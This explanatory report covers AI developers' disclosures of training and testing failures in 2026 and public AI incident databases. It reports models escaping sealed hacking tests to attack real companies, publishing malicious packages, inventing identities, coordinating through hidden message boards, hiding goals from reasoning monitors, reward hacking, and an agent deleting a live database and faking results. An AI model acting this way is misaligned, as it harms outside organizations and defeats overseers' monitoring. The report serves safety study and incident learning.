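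The Opus 4.6 system card also reported a possible symptom in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task alongside its ordinary work without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 did so only 26% of the time. Anthropic suggested two possible reasons for such omissions: the models had learned partly from reasoning written by earlier models, and they sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in their visible answers, where training could shape it. The larger leak is now another possible cause, though nobody has shown that it caused the drop, and the two models differ in many other ways. Still, an engineer who sees a similar drop in her own model now has good reason to inspect the scoring code.

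Details can change when others repeat a disclosure. Anthropic gave the 8% figure in its discussion of Mythos Preview and wrote only that the error "also affected" the two other models. Redwood Research later applied 8% to all three. That may be correct, but Anthropic's wording does not establish it.

### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research objected most strongly to Anthropic repeating the mistake. It argued that after finding the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have reworked its process so that reasoning could not leak to graders again. It warned that similar mistakes could be fatal once models are more dangerous, and that they will become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI systems, which may overlook them.

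Redwood also gave Anthropic some credit. The company's safety case relied little on reading the model's reasoning, so keeping that reasoning unscored had not been a top priority. Redwood also did not regard the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

Redwood also recommended looking more closely at the parts of training that influence a model most, such as the end. It conceded that an inspector might have no representative sample before the first full training run. An audit might therefore have come too late for Opus 4.6 but in time for Mythos Preview.

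Another developer could also learn this lesson too narrowly. Developers try to keep several things besides reasoning out of training, such as examples that resemble their hidden safety tests, because a model trained on these may learn to recognize a test. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guessed that ordinary training, more than the accidental leaks, explains why Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspected that pressure on Claude's answers can spread to its reasoning because the two are not sharply separated. A company that only fixed its scoring code might leave most of the problem in place.

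Fixing the code also does not fix later models. Anthropic starts training each new model partly on reasoning written by earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood has the same concern about OpenAI, which sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs.

### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI published an account of its own error in May 2026. According to Redwood Research, language models acting as graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the error with an automated scanner, so other developers could learn from its account, but not from Anthropic's April passage, that software can search old training runs for this error.

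OpenAI sent Redwood a draft before publishing. The draft left out facts that Redwood needed to judge the main claims, so Redwood asked about them. OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions, which made the final version more informative.

OpenAI argued that the leak had probably done little damage. It found that giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave, and that monitorability, a measure of how well a reader can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also reran the training and found that the measure did not change. Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional worry it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

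The remaining worry is that these checks could miss small effects. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not, and they agreed about as often as two graders that had not seen it and whose instructions differed slightly. If the second pair disagrees 3% of the time, which Redwood thought plausible, the comparison would not detect an effect on 1% of scores.

Redwood described a scenario that the public evidence could not rule out. The grader scored 1.5% of all episodes. Suppose the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only the episodes with such mentions. The penalty would then fall on 1.5 in 100,000 of all episodes. (Redwood's post gives 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high for those inputs.) The model might learn to stop mentioning these goals, and its monitorability score would stay the same because the rest of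 its reasoning would not have changed.

Whether such a rare penalty could teach the model anything depends on the number of training episodes. The penalty would apply to 15 episodes in a run of one million and 15,000 in a run of one billion. OpenAI knows the real number but withheld it as commercially sensitive. Redwood called that number the most important fact missing from the account. Redwood suspected that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's training could exceed the total used in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades.

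OpenAI's partial answer was a set of experiments in which it had deliberately exposed reasoning to grading. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The features of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, including how confident it sounded, did not change. Redwood found this compelling for those features. But the experiments did not test whether a habit of occasionally admitting to bad goals might disappear faster than a confident tone would appear. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered its scenario unlikely but could not share why. Redwood estimated around a 3% chance that the leak had led the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals.

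How reassuring the account is therefore depends on what readers assume about the missing facts. Redwood found it very reasonable if those facts favor OpenAI, somewhat weaker if readers count only the evidence presented, and "absolutely not convincing" if they suppose OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade them. A rival that trusts OpenAI would still need more information to decide whether to retrain a model with the same fault, because the decision depends on how the scale of its own training compares with a number it doesn't have.

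### Whether one disclosure led to the other

OpenAI's disclosure came about a month after Anthropic's, but that does not show that one caused the other. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was already on the way to finding its own error. In the same post that criticized Anthropic, Redwood Research said it had heard that some people at OpenAI were working hard to keep the chain of thought out of training. OpenAI had also published its methods for measuring monitorability in December 2025. A month is also a short time to build a scanner, search past runs, retrain a model and write up the results, though AI tools now make such work much faster.

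OpenAI consulted the organization that had just criticized Anthropic for the same mistake while preparing its account, so it very probably knew about Anthropic's April disclosure before publishing. The disclosure may have made OpenAI's search more urgent. It may also have made OpenAI more willing to publish, since the second company to admit a mistake risks less embarrassment than the first. None of this is documented. It seems somewhat more likely than not that OpenAI would have found the fault without Anthropic's disclosure, but it is harder to guess whether OpenAI would have told anyone.

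The link between Redwood's criticism and Anthropic's repair is equally uncertain. Anthropic stopped making changes to its training environments in April, the same month it disclosed the error, and attributed the decision to problems it had found itself.

### Anthropic's month-long repair

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, describes that repair in unusual detail. By the spring, the company was producing RL environments, the tasks and scoring programs on which a model trains, faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment, but a person had to rule on each one it flagged, and faults were piling up faster than staff could fix them. Anthropic had traced the leaked reasoning to several misconfigurations and, while searching for the cause, found other problems in code that had grown messy over time.

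In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. One group of engineers rebuilt the underlying software so that every environment and reward had to follow an agreed specification, and added technical barriers against accidentally training on the chain of thought. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. The company also rebuilt its review process, which repaired environments had to pass before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

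According to the same account, Anthropic noticed in February 2026 that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version from before the habits appeared, and changed the training environments that had caused them. Within hours, another company could search its own training logs for similar notes.

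To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports spending a month on repairs, but because it concentrated exploitable environments, it doesn't show how much harm comes from a normal mix, in which a tenth of the environments have faults and some of those faults can't be exploited.

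Anthropic acknowledged that under the new process, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. OpenAI had made a similar error with GPT-4o, but in that case it overrode warnings from human testers, and the numbers had looked fine. A company that adopts the automated review should also check a sample of the warnings its staff dismiss, because the review alone won't catch these mistakes.

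The account omits much of what a rival would need to repeat the repair, including the specification, the detectors, the number of environments and how the flagged 10% divided among the different faults. It also does not report how many faulty environments have got through since. Other developers could have used the account in April, but it appeared about four months after the freeze began, as part of Anthropic's response to security tests in which its models had broken into real computer systems.

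## What followed OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure of a security-test breach

Unlike the chain-of-thought case, the break-ins that led Anthropic to publish its August account left a dated public record of one developer searching its own runs because of another's disclosure. The break-ins happened during tests of how well a model can hack. In a common format, called capture the flag, the tester hides secret text (the flag) on a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Developers turn off many of their usual safeguards for these tests to measure everything the model can do, so safety depends mostly on keeping the test environment cut off from the internet.

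### From OpenAI to Anthropic in two days

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The models had been taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI considered highly isolated. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in software connected to that environment, reached the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

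The notice gave few details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on July 24 Helen Toner of Georgetown University called for far more, so that others could learn from the case. Anthropic had begun reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests on July 23, and it stopped the tests that day after seeing signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems. On July 27 it contacted those organizations and the company that had built the tests. On July 30 Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the review and urged other laboratories to do the same.

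The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed it in three months. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. After OpenAI's disclosure, the search took two days. Without the disclosure, Anthropic would probably have kept missing the incidents for some time.

A short notice was enough because Anthropic needed to know only the symptom. A model that reaches the internet from a sealed test leaves web addresses in its transcript, and anyone who has the transcripts can look for them without knowing how OpenAI's models got out. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw, whereas Claude had used a connection that somebody had left open. An engineer who only patched the same software would have missed the open connection.

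Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which, by its description, Claude could have obtained internet access. Zvi summarized this as Claude having unintended access that many times, which goes slightly further than Anthropic's description. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests. A reviewer who read a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and a 10% chance of seeing the single run that later worried Anthropic most.

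Even the full review missed an incident, because the AI agents it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. It included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed on September 9 in an assessment of all four. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training. A simple filter for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Another developer would do well to start with the simple filter. The original fault was a mistaken belief about which tests had internet access, and a search that starts by choosing the tests likely to have it can repeat the mistake.

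### Irregular's role

Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI developers, had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude did have internet access, but according to Anthropic neither company knew.

A supplier can spread a fault in this way by building an environment once and using it for several customers. Each customer assumed that the environment was sealed and passed that assumption on to its model. One of Irregular's scenarios also used a made-up company whose name matched a real website, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). In Anthropic's runs of such a test, Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and attacked it. OpenAI and Google had incidents with the same kind of name clash. This similarity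 suggests a common source, and Irregular has since confirmed that a single issue caused the incidents in its tests.

It is less clear why the connection was open. Anthropic blamed both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. Sabin reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that a source told Axios the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that were typically connected to the internet. The remedy depends on the cause. If somebody chose a wrong setting, checking the connection before each run would catch it. If Irregular normally allowed internet access and its customers did not realize, the two sides also need to write down what each expects, because they may have misunderstood each other about other things too.

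The warning then spread through the same supplier. On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during its tests. It also mentioned related incidents at other laboratories, according to a notice that OpenAI (2026) published on August 4. OpenAI therefore learned of a separate break-in by its own models eight days after its disclosure, through the search that the disclosure had prompted. Irregular has not publicly said that Anthropic's call led to its notices, but the timing leaves little doubt that the call did, unless Irregular already knew of the fault.

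A supplier is well placed to give such warnings because it knows which customers used the faulty environment, can tell them exactly what to look for, and does not have to publish anything. But it can warn only its own customers, and only after somebody notices the fault. Irregular's tests had been producing evidence since January. If Irregular had spotted the January incident and told its customers, it could have prevented those in April and May. Semafor reported that Irregular later cut off internet access for the models it tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* includes plans for a white paper on running such tests securely.

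### The UK institute, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own tests without relying on anyone else's disclosure. The tests began on July 25. On July 28, its security team saw unusual data leaving a research system, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3 and published its findings the next day. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

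AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It started these tests four days after OpenAI's notice and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own tests, a step Anthropic had not yet announced. OpenAI's notice was about models escaping from a sealed environment, so testers who had chosen to allow internet access could easily have thought it did not apply to them. AISI later acknowledged it had been too slow to reconsider open access as models improved. It is unclear from the published accounts whether Anthropic had privately warned AISI.

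Meta's incident became public on August 5, when Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating.

Google took the longest to disclose its incidents publicly. In May, during Irregular's tests, its model Gemini entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice by using publicly available login details. No public evidence suggests that Google or Irregular knew of this before July. Irregular says it notified all the affected laboratories in late July, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) gives the same timing for Google. Google made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular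 on changes to its testing. It said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it, and confirmed the incidents on September 18, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice.

| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Made public | What led to its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From July 10, with signs in May | July 19 | July 21 | OpenAI's own security alert |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | July 23–24 | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure |
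| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unclear | By July 29 | August 4 | Notice from Irregular |
| AISI | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 | AISI's own security monitoring |
| Meta | Unclear | Probably late July | August 5 | Probably notice from Irregular |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| Google | May | Late July | September 18 | Notice from Irregular |

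The dates are unclear because the evidence conflicts. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) dates all the incidents in Irregular's tests to May, but Anthropic's incidents began in January. Constantin also writes in the headline that Irregular informed all four laboratories, but Anthropic informed Irregular.

Google kept quiet about the episode because it did not regard it as misalignment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google called it a case of "mistaken identity" in which Gemini took real companies for simulated ones and stopped when it recognized the error. How a company classifies a failure can therefore determine whether anyone else hears of it.

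### How the diagnosis changed

Anthropic's first diagnosis was close to Google's. On July 30 it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) Its prompts had stated that Claude had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped after concluding that its target was real.

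On August 31 Anthropic also named two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By September 9 the company had experiments supporting this view and was calling motivated reasoning "biased reasoning".

In the most worrying run, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package into a public software registry, and fifteen real systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's researchers later edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from various points, a method called resampling. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence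 was unambiguous. When the researchers showed single pieces of the original evidence to separate copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to judge that evidence real. Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote to judge what Claude believed.

Resampling also weakened the reassuring case, in which the newest model stopped attacking. In most reruns it continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Google's defense of Gemini also relies on the model having stopped. Three stops are better evidence than one, but Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, did not mention any reruns in her statement quoted in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

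A company that acted only on Anthropic's July account would have isolated its test environments, rewritten its prompts and checked its suppliers. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, so the quick account was worth publishing. But the company might have blamed the test setup for everything the model did, and released a model that acts recklessly whenever it has legitimate internet access.

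AISI's results suggest that this is a real danger. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's tests, although nobody had left the connection open by mistake. AISI's setup also had faults, including prompts that wrongly led some agents to think the task had no legitimate solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Constantin argued that the laboratories' incidents were largely one problem at one supplier. That persuasively explains the open connection, but not what the models did once they were online.

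The same company might also have relied on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that check and block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior.

OpenAI's explanation also changed. Its July notice described models that were extremely focused on a narrow goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, added that agents meant to work separately had left messages for one another in shared software, divided up the work, and adopted one another's goals. The first message dated from May 12, two weeks before the first unintended internet access. A developer that searched its records in July only for internet access would have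 missed this earlier sign. On August 4, AISI had reported similar behavior, in which one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used.

Anthropic has not determined what caused its models' behavior. In August it suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. In September it reported that biased reasoning had not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. A developer that removed its exploitable environments might therefore reduce recklessness without reducing biased reasoning much.

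### Anthropic's practices for testing partners

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and the tester should verify this before every test. The tester should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and with no internet access, and tell it to stop and report if it finds one.

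Prompts should specify which systems the model may attack. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but a model that discovers a claim is false has reason to doubt what else is real.

Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, a step that the other organizations' accounts support. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach, yet those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This comparison does not isolate the effect of impossibility, because agents also spent more effort on hard tasks, but AISI likewise suspected that near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules.

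Finally, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. OpenAI had monitored much of its training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the breach. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's monitoring had a similar gap, especially in tests run by outsiders.

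The list does not include a way for the model to abandon a task. Anthropic's January incident, which the company had not yet described publicly, suggests the list should include one, because the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own breach and is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

In August, Anthropic also used simulations that drew on the OpenAI and AISI incidents to test the model it had trained on 80 exploitable environments. Another language model generated the results of the tested model's actions, so no real system was at risk. The break-outs and attacks described earlier occurred in these simulations. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing details that helped it build the simulations.

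In September Anthropic added a test situation based on parts of OpenAI's breach, as well as a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going out of bounds. In a recreation of Anthropic's own Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the results may not predict what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviors to its pre-release checks. A lesson from OpenAI's breach thus helped change how another developer tests its models, and there are documents from each stage of that process. The record of staff moves never provides such documentation.

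### Why quieter failures may spread less well

Victims of a break-in can disclose it themselves. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and published before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. Developers also have to contact the owners of affected systems, so more people outside the company know what happened. Journalists take an interest in hacking, and reporters revealed Meta's and Google's cases. By contrast, when training accidentally penalizes a model for honest reasoning, no outsider receives a notice, and the transcripts contain no web address that would reveal the fault.

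The same alignment failures had already appeared in milder forms. Anthropic had reported in system cards that Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login details during a task, and that Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. No public account describes another developer reviewing its own runs because of those reports.

Knowledge of subtle warning signs also failed to spread within OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out the shared software, the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand its significance. They removed exposed login details and rebuilt the software, which happened to erase the messages. The hacking tests then resumed. By July 8 the agents had built a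 new board, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

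## Public incident databases

The July break-ins harmed identifiable organizations and made the news, so they soon appeared in public incident databases. These databases collect accounts of events in which AI caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the AI researcher Sean McGregor began building in 2018. He took the idea from aviation and nuclear power, which keep systematic records of their failures. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalled that AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. He intended the database for product managers, risk officers and engineers.

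### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a link to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and most links lead to news stories. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) details how an editor then processes each submission. The editor first files the story as a report, then decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. Twelve stories about the same break-in therefore produce one incident with twelve reports.

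To qualify, a story must describe a specific event in which an AI system helped cause harm or nearly did. The editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the event qualifies, the editor writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, then lists the developer, the organization that deployed the system, anyone harmed, and the systems involved. The editor does not investigate the event or judge whether the allegations are true.

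Classification is the last step and often does not happen. The database hosts several classification schemes, some sorting incidents by type of harm and one by technical cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that none covers the whole database. A separate project at MIT uses language models to classify the incidents because there are too many for people to review carefully, according to the *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT, 2026).

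A few people find most of the material. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the 657 incidents recorded by May 2024. The top seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for just over 70% of these. Daniel Atherton, who is also an editor, had submitted 23%, and his interests affect what the database contains. In *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), he explained that a cluster of incidents from Kosovo appeared that spring partly because he had decided to work backward through the local press. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often harm occurs.

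The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. Editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, and the incident numbering has since passed 1,780, as the database's *Large language model developers* page shows. The actual number of incidents is a little lower because editors retire duplicates.

### Two other collections

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses far less human labor than the AI Incident Database. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the database. It draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards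 Monitor*. An AI system then summarizes each event, labels it and explains the label.

Much of the difference comes from hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. In one week that November, the monitor's hazards included a forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and Norway's limits on new data centers. An engineer looking for model failures would have to search through many entries like these.

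The third collection is the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. As at the AI Incident Database, people submit and review entries, but AIAAIC also accepts controversies in which nobody has shown any harm, such as a complaint that Adobe trained an image generator on a competitor's pictures. It had 905 entries in May 2024 and now has more than 2,000. It records the technology and its purpose. When Agarwal and Nene compared the two databases, the AI Incident Database had no separate fields for these, only six fields matched, and AIAAIC reserved its data on harms for premium members.

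### What an engineer could learn from one entry

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* collects five news stories about the event, but its own text covers less than half of what another developer would need.

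| Part of the lesson | What the entry offers |
|---|---|
| Symptom | The agent deleted live data, invented test results and fake data, and wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion |
| Conditions | A freeze and repeated instructions not to change anything, but no details of the agent's permissions or the model behind it |
| Cause | Only a label that a machine assigned, "lack of capability or robustness" |
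| Test | None |
| Fix | An apology from Replit's chief executive, in a headline |

An engineer could still act on this by removing the agent's permission to delete live data instead of relying on written instructions to protect it. She could also have staff check for themselves whether they can restore a database, since the agent was wrong about this. An editor added a link to a similar case involving a Google coding tool, which suggests that the problem is not limited to Replit.

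She could not find out why the agent ignored the freeze. It may have lost track of the instruction in a long session, which would call for better handling of long sessions, or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks above all else, which would call for different training. The machine-assigned label implies the first explanation without evidence. The same scheme has a separate category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, so anyone who searched that category for alignment failures would miss this case. The software that finds similar incidents by their wording is even less helpful, since one incident it suggests is about a security robot that fell into a fountain.

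Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced at the time that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. That is probably the most useful fact about the incident for other developers, but the entry's description omits it. The OECD's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), also omits it and gives no technical cause.

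Entries can be much better when companies publish their own accounts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, on OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, links to disclosures by both companies and to an outside team's technical reconstruction. The database can also be fast. Editors created this entry on July 22, 2026, the day after OpenAI's announcement and the day before Anthropic began its own search. But Anthropic credited OpenAI's disclosure with prompting that search, and an engineer who followed the news would already have seen the announcement.

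### Who uses the databases

Researchers use public incident databases heavily. For example, in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) hand-coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by who was harmed and how. Most incidents involved problems with how people used the system, including deliberate misuse, and most harmed someone other than the user. The researchers excluded the OECD's monitor because it was automated and defined incidents too broadly. They also acknowledged that public data did not let them examine a system's components, which is where an engineer would usually start.

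Policymakers and journalists use the databases too. McGregor reports that the OECD built its common framework for reporting incidents partly on his project's work. In Time, Booth (2026) used the AI Incident Database to report that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD's monitor displays a note that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, since both depend on what the press covers. The AI Incident Database has also sought money from firms that sell risk and compliance services, and offered them early access to data and a say in its development (*Funding the AIID*). That is a sensible way to pay editors, but it may shift the database's focus further toward compliance staff and away from the people who train models.

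There is little evidence that those people use the databases. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and accepted the criticism that news stories contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid the same mistakes. They found some exceptions, such as studies of software bugs and of how companies monitor deployed models, but these covered narrow fields and the few incidents with enough information. They argued that the database is more valuable as a record of how society reacts to AI failures.

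The database's editors had tried to get the missing detail from companies. From the start of 2023 they tagged responses, defined as public, official acknowledgments by whoever built or deployed the system. A full response would also explain what happened, why, and what the company was doing to prevent a repeat. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents since then had any response. Even that figure overstates how often companies responded, because 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not meet the definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or legislators, or a spokesperson's answer to a reporter. Five were official and proactive, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. All five expressed an intention to learn, but none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

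A larger study appears to show much more activity. *When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the reported responses to 9,705 entries from all three collections, with one news article representing each entry. Sorting the responses in 6,893 of these entries required adding four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Between 77% and 81% of the sorted entries contained at least one response in the added categories.

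The two studies differ mostly in what they count. The second counts a lawsuit against a developer as a response, although a lawsuit is not an official acknowledgment. Popchanovska and colleagues also counted announced commitments without checking whether anyone carried them out, and did not assess whether the responses worked. An engineer could learn from their data that companies often restrict a feature after an incident, but not which restrictions are worth copying.

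### Why companies hold back

McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute incidents themselves, since they have the engineers and the logs. In June 2026 he acknowledged that they had not, and blamed the law. To win damages for a harmful product, a plaintiff has to establish harm. In an American lawsuit, each side can also demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, so a company's honest internal account of how and why a model hurt somebody could help the plaintiff prove that harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits pending. McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems as products in the same way.

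Fear of lawsuits explains some of the record well. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of accidentally scoring their models' reasoning, a fault that seems unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. But the same companies published detailed accounts of break-ins at real organizations, where the legal risk was greater. OpenAI had little choice once Hugging Face had gone public, but Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that harmed organizations receive fuller responses than harmed users, although organizations can usually afford better lawyers. Fear of lawsuits is probably a barrier, but not the only one. OpenAI, for instance, cited commercial sensitivity when it withheld the number of its training episodes.

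McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, without adding to the company's liability. He is working with Arcadia Impact, a nonprofit, on how to arrange this. He recommends that governments start with security incidents, which officials already have long experience of collecting reports on.

To apply the remedy to the scoring bug, an engineer would describe the leak to a company lawyer, who would help write a rule that no scoring program may receive the model's reasoning. The rule could prevent a repeat without including a damaging account of the leak. However, American law protects confidential requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still question the engineer under oath about the leak. Federal courts generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that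 a product was defective, so writing the rule is safer than writing an account of what happened.

The larger weakness is that nothing leaves the company. McGregor's arrangement makes it more likely that somebody records a failure and that colleagues act on it, but it may make release less likely, since lawyers now control the record. A company could publish the rules without the incidents behind them. Anthropic's practices for testing partners are close to this, and a tester can follow "check the connection before every test" without knowing about any break-in. But a rule is hard to adapt without its history. An engineer who knows only that reasoning must stay out of the scoring program might never think to examine models she has already trained.

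### Failures found inside a laboratory

The AI Incident Database would leave out many of a company's failures even if the company had no fear of lawsuits. Its reliance on news reports is part of the reason, though editors also accept companies' own posts. The requirement of harm excludes more. Near misses count, but only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. In the editors' guide, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power is a near miss, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually isn't. A bad model that a developer catches with its own tests would probably be excluded for a similar reason.

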